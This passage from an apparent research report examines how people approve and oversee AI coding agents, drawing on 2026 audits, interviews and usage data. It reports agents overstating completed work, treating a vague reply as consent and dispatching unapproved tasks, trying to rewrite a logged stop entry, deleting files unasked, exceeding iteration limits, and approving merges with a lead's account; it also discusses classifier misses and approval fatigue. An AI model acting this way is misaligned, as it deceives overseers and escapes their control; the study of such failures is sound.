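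The training problem may again be a cause, because graders that see only the report may reward a convincing claim of success as much as success. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation. OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by an earlier language model, o3, and trained it to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

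Unclear descriptions of tool results are another cause, and an easier one to fix. When a search returns 20 documents, an agent may report that the archive contains only 20, even though there may be more. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents overclaimed in 62 to 100 per cent of answers when a tool's description of its results was misleading. Clear wording cut errors about the scope of a search to 8 per cent and errors about completeness to zero. It hardly reduced errors about where identifiers came from, and agents still presented a document's number as a scan's number 94 per cent of the time.

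A report can also be wrong when most of its details are right. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 per cent of the false claims it collected overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the user's pull request tracked a different branch, so the request was still unfinished. A plan with the steps "merge, test, upload" would have looked complete too. An acceptance criterion that the pull request must contain the new changes would have exposed the mistake.

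A precise plan makes false reports easier to catch. If the manager's plan includes "open every file in exports-old before deciding", software can check the log to see whether the agent opened each file, rather than trust the agent's report. A vague step such as "make sure the folder is not needed" is harder to check, because the agent can report that it did this and no single log entry would disprove it.

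## Records of approval steps in working projects

Project logs, interviews with developers and usage data from AI companies provide evidence of how people handle approval requests over weeks of ordinary work, when they are busy and agents keep asking. Experiments can test whether people catch a fault in a plan, but they can't show how people respond to requests over that long a period.

### A workflow with approval at every stage

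In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Rodrigo Abdo and Pedro Brom audited their own work with Claude Code between 11 September and the end of October 2026. They followed nine features, or separate jobs, in seven projects. Four of the features were software, and the other five concerned books and research papers, including the paper that reports the audit.

Each job goes through six stages:

1. The agent interviews the user and writes down one decision, with the alternatives they rejected.
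2. It writes a specification, with a source for every technical claim.
3. It writes a plan, with a way to verify each step.
4. It splits the plan into tasks, lists the files each task may change, and groups the tasks into blocks.
5. Agents carry out the tasks.
6. The agent archives the documents and proposes lessons for later projects.

The user must approve each document in words before the next stage starts. During the work, a coordinating agent gives each task to a new executing agent, along with only the task's file list and a standard instruction to change nothing else.

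Before a round of work, the coordinating agent records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder. After each block, it makes a new list and compares it with the first. Under the *stop rule*, the round should stop if any changed file was not declared by a task executed so far in that round. For example, if the tasks declared only chapter3.tex and figures.py, a change to notes.txt should stop the round.

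The check doesn't cover files outside the project folder. Because D grows during the round, the check also misses cases where a later task alters a file that an earlier task declared. The coordinating agent also has to apply the stop rule to itself.

### What the file checks caught

The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. Nearly all the unfinished tasks belonged to two long book revisions, and the agents completed 225 of the 227 tasks in the other seven features.

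The table shows what caused the undeclared changes in the 11 checks, out of 247, that the coordinating agent flagged.

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Checks that stopped the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-synchronisation software | 6 | 3 |
| The coordinating agent, working outside any task | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| An executing agent | 1 | 1 |

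Three of the four stops were therefore false alarms caused by synchronisation software. After two of them, the authors told the agent to carry on without asking at each step. The check did not stop the work in seven flagged cases. In two of these, the round halted anyway because a task had failed its own test. In another, the coordinating agent deleted the synchronisation files without asking and then paused. In the remaining four, it carried on.

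The true number of undeclared changes is higher than these 11 checks suggest. Abdo and Brom read all the entries and found undeclared changes in some that the agent had marked as clean. At least three times, the agent had also taken a new starting list that already included changes made outside any task. Nobody can recompute the checks now, because the agent saved file lists only for whole rounds.

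The executing agents mostly kept to their declared files. The one undeclared change they left in the project folder was some cache files from a syntax check an agent ran unprompted. But they broke other rules. One agent deleted temporary folders without asking and reworked code nobody had asked it to change. Since every task came with a file list, the audit can't show whether the lists made the agents more careful.

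### How a vague reply became approval

The coordinating agent once asked the authors whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to a list that the authors had already approved. A reviewing agent objected that the authors had not approved the new tasks and that one of them left a decision to the executing agent. The coordinating agent edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, without asking the authors.

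The authors later objected to the new figures and ordered the agent to restore the old ones. The file check flagged the restoration because no task had declared it, and the coordinating agent logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to "yes, continued", but the original entry survived because the script targeted the wrong row. The agent checked the next block four minutes later, with no message from the authors in between.

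Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks, impose the stops and require approval for tasks added during the work. They haven't tested this, but it would at least prevent an agent from rewriting the record of its own checks.

Automated reviewers can also mistake vague wording for consent. Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had asked for, and it let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to overwriting the project's shared history.

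### Faults in documents awaiting approval

In the audited workflow, a reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects before the user receives it. The coordinating agent has to fix any blocking faults before handing the document over. The reviewing agent reported at least one blocking fault in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and task list. Common faults were technical claims with no proof, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and verification steps that nobody could run as written.

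Nobody checked whether these faults were real. The reviewing agent found nothing wrong in only 5 of 111 reports, although it was instructed to expect that result most of the time, so it may have been too strict. It also wasn't fully independent, because in 39 of 81 recorded requests the coordinating agent had added its own text, such as a claim that it had already fixed earlier faults.

Of the thirty repeat reviews that followed a report with no blocking faults, six found blocking faults in the revised document. If an agent revises a document that a user approved because it passed review, somebody has to review the new version.

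The audit has serious limits as evidence about approval in general. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and chose what to study. Claude Code analysed the data under their direction, using logs it had written, and no second person checked how it classified the causes. The study had no comparison condition, so it can't show whether six stages of approval led to better work than one stage or none. The unflattering findings are the easiest to believe, because Abdo and Brom had little reason to exaggerate them.

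### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares limits written in a prompt with limits that software enforces. In 14 runs, agents translated parts of a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. People wrote the specification and plan, and every run started from the same code.

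In 11 of the runs, one agent did the translation and another reviewed it. Each agent had a limited number of iterations, meaning calls to the language model along with the tool calls that follow. In eight runs a program counted the iterations, and no agent exceeded the limit. In the other three the limit appeared only in the instructions, and agents often exceeded it. One reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

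The two sets of runs also used different agent software, and the researchers had built the tool with enforced limits. Other differences between the tools may have affected the costs, which makes the cost comparison hard to interpret but casts little doubt on the overrun.

The researchers similarly used a script to enforce part of the approval process. It kept agents from getting far ahead of the people checking them by preventing them from opening a new group of about five files while three finished groups were waiting for approval, or while a waiting group contained a failed translation. No run finished more than 16 files, close to the 15 that three groups would hold, so the wait for approval probably slowed the fastest runs.

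The approved plan did not cover everything that influenced the agents. The specification left open how to translate one file, which defined how precisely the program stores numbers. Some agents used proper number types and others used plain integers as placeholders. Both versions passed every test because the translated code never used those definitions. In one run, the agent flagged the file for human review and saved a note in its private memory. In three later runs, the agent skipped the file because of that note, which was not in the shared project records. Someone who had approved the specification and plan would have had no reason to know about the note.

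### A large change that nobody reviewed closely

In one case, a large change apparently succeeded with very little human review. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a program of about 718,000 lines. Closing a panel in the program used to end the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to keep running and to reappear when the panel was reopened. No existing test covered this behaviour.

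The agent wrote a specification and compared it with the code in 14 cycles, making about 85 corrections. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code and compared it with the specification in 17 more cycles, making 116 corrections. The agent made these 201 corrections before anyone ran the program, although 25 are estimates because some records were lost. The work took three days, changed 189 files and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm only skimmed the 55-page specification, and nobody reviewed the code. The program worked on its first run, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions.

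The agent stopped checking the code after finding no faults in two consecutive cycles, but the number of faults had not fallen steadily before then. It found only 2 faults in one cycle, then 7, 8 and 13 in the next three. Much later, after five cycles with 3 or 4 faults each, it found 10 in another. A single cycle with few or no faults was therefore weak evidence that the code was finished. The same language model wrote and checked everything, so it could also have missed the same fault every time.

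The work was also larger than planned. The frozen specification covered 160 files, but the agent changed 189. The stop rule in Abdo and Brom's workflow would have halted this job unless somebody extended the list of declared files.

This is a single case, and Abenhaïm's company sells the agent. It shows that a job can go well when the person approving the specification has barely read it. But Abenhaïm had written the whole program and could see at once whether the panel worked. In the cloud storage example, the manager doesn't know what exports-old contains, and the damage might go unnoticed until an auditor asks for an invoice.

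### How developers oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used agents at least weekly for professional work. It describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the work, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched agents work. Many put effort into planning so they would have less to review and repair later. They split work into small tasks and sometimes wrote a piece of code themselves to show the agent what they meant. This supports the argument that people put useful knowledge into plans, but several then relied on the plan when reviewing the result. One developer said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. The earlier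 remark that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's work comes from this research.

Some developers also took other shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming the agent's summary, or trusting the agent when it used a library they didn't know. The last shortcut is risky because developers supervise the agent least when they are least able to notice a mistake. Nobody could read everything the agents produced, so Dhanorkar and colleagues don't consider these shortcuts lazy.

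How carefully people reviewed also depended on what was at stake. One developer, who worked on software that other teams relied on, said, "I approve every single line." Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Correcting an agent created more work, because each new version could contain unrelated changes, and some developers felt they had to review all of it again.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, and the interviews predate agents that often work for hours at a time. People may watch such agents more because more can go wrong, or less because watching for hours is tedious.

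### How often people approve, interrupt or switch off approval

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39 per cent of its plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI, which doesn't get bored, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it handles.

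The rejected plans are better evidence, since they suggest that people don't approve plans automatically. However, Anthropic doesn't explain why users rejected them. Some may have found a fault, while others may have wanted more detail or changed their minds. Frequent rejections also don't show that people are rejecting the faulty plans. In the experiment with six everyday tasks, people trusted faulty plans almost as often as correct ones.

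Many users reduce the number of approval requests or avoid them entirely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 62 per cent of users have either used that setting or told the agent to stop requesting approval for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues noticed similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

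*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on stepping in when something looks wrong. That works only if they are watching and the action is slow enough to stop, and deleting a folder may take less than a second.

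### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without really reading them, sets in because reading each one takes effort and rarely turns up anything wrong. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer rejected seven of them. If a person took 20 seconds to read each request, finding those seven would take four hours, or about 34 minutes each.

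Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers handled approval requests while doing coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. Testers blocked about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

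The published counts also show how much a person adds to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone blocked 937 commands (89.0 per cent), and adding the testers raised the total to 943 (89.6 per cent). The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The 88 per cent chance of saving the invoices in the worked example also depended on the two failing independently.

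The testers probably cared less than people who are protecting their own work. They also saw single commands, not plans, so the 13.6 per cent doesn't show how often someone would notice that a plan deletes exports-old. Anthropic published the results to justify making the classifier the default reviewer. OpenAI and Cursor have similar products. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, says that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. All three companies benefit if customers accept automated review, but the decline over a session also fits older research on how people monitor reliable machines.

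Reviewing one plan instead of many actions should reduce fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on agents also lose the skills that review requires. They cite Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, which holds that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less prepared the operator is to step in. They recommend that organisations train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and make sure they keep practising the work they oversee.

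### Recorded and considered approvals

A recorded approval shows only that somebody clicked a button, sent a reply or used the right account. It doesn't show whether that person understood what would happen, had time to examine it and felt free to refuse, all of which a considered approval requires. If a manager types "fine, go ahead" under a 40-step plan, the log will contain an approval whether or not the manager read every step.

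An approval record doesn't always show that a person was involved. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that at one fintech startup, a coding agent used the technical lead's account to approve 71 of 263 merges into the main code (27 per cent), and that those merges had no other approval.

How the software asks for approval may also affect how much people think. At the end of one job in Abdo and Brom's audit, the agent presented eight proposed lessons one at a time, and the authors approved three and refused five. In another project, they approved all the lessons at once. The second set may have been better, but nobody can tell from the log.

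Other records offer clues, such as how long a plan was open before somebody approved it and whether the reader asked a question or changed anything. None of these is conclusive. For example, a person can leave a plan open without reading it. A company could learn more by inserting a harmless fake fault into a plan, much as Anthropic did with commands, and counting how many reviewers object. It would have to do this rarely, to avoid adding to reviewers' fatigue, and cancel the faulty step automatically, so that approving it does no damage.
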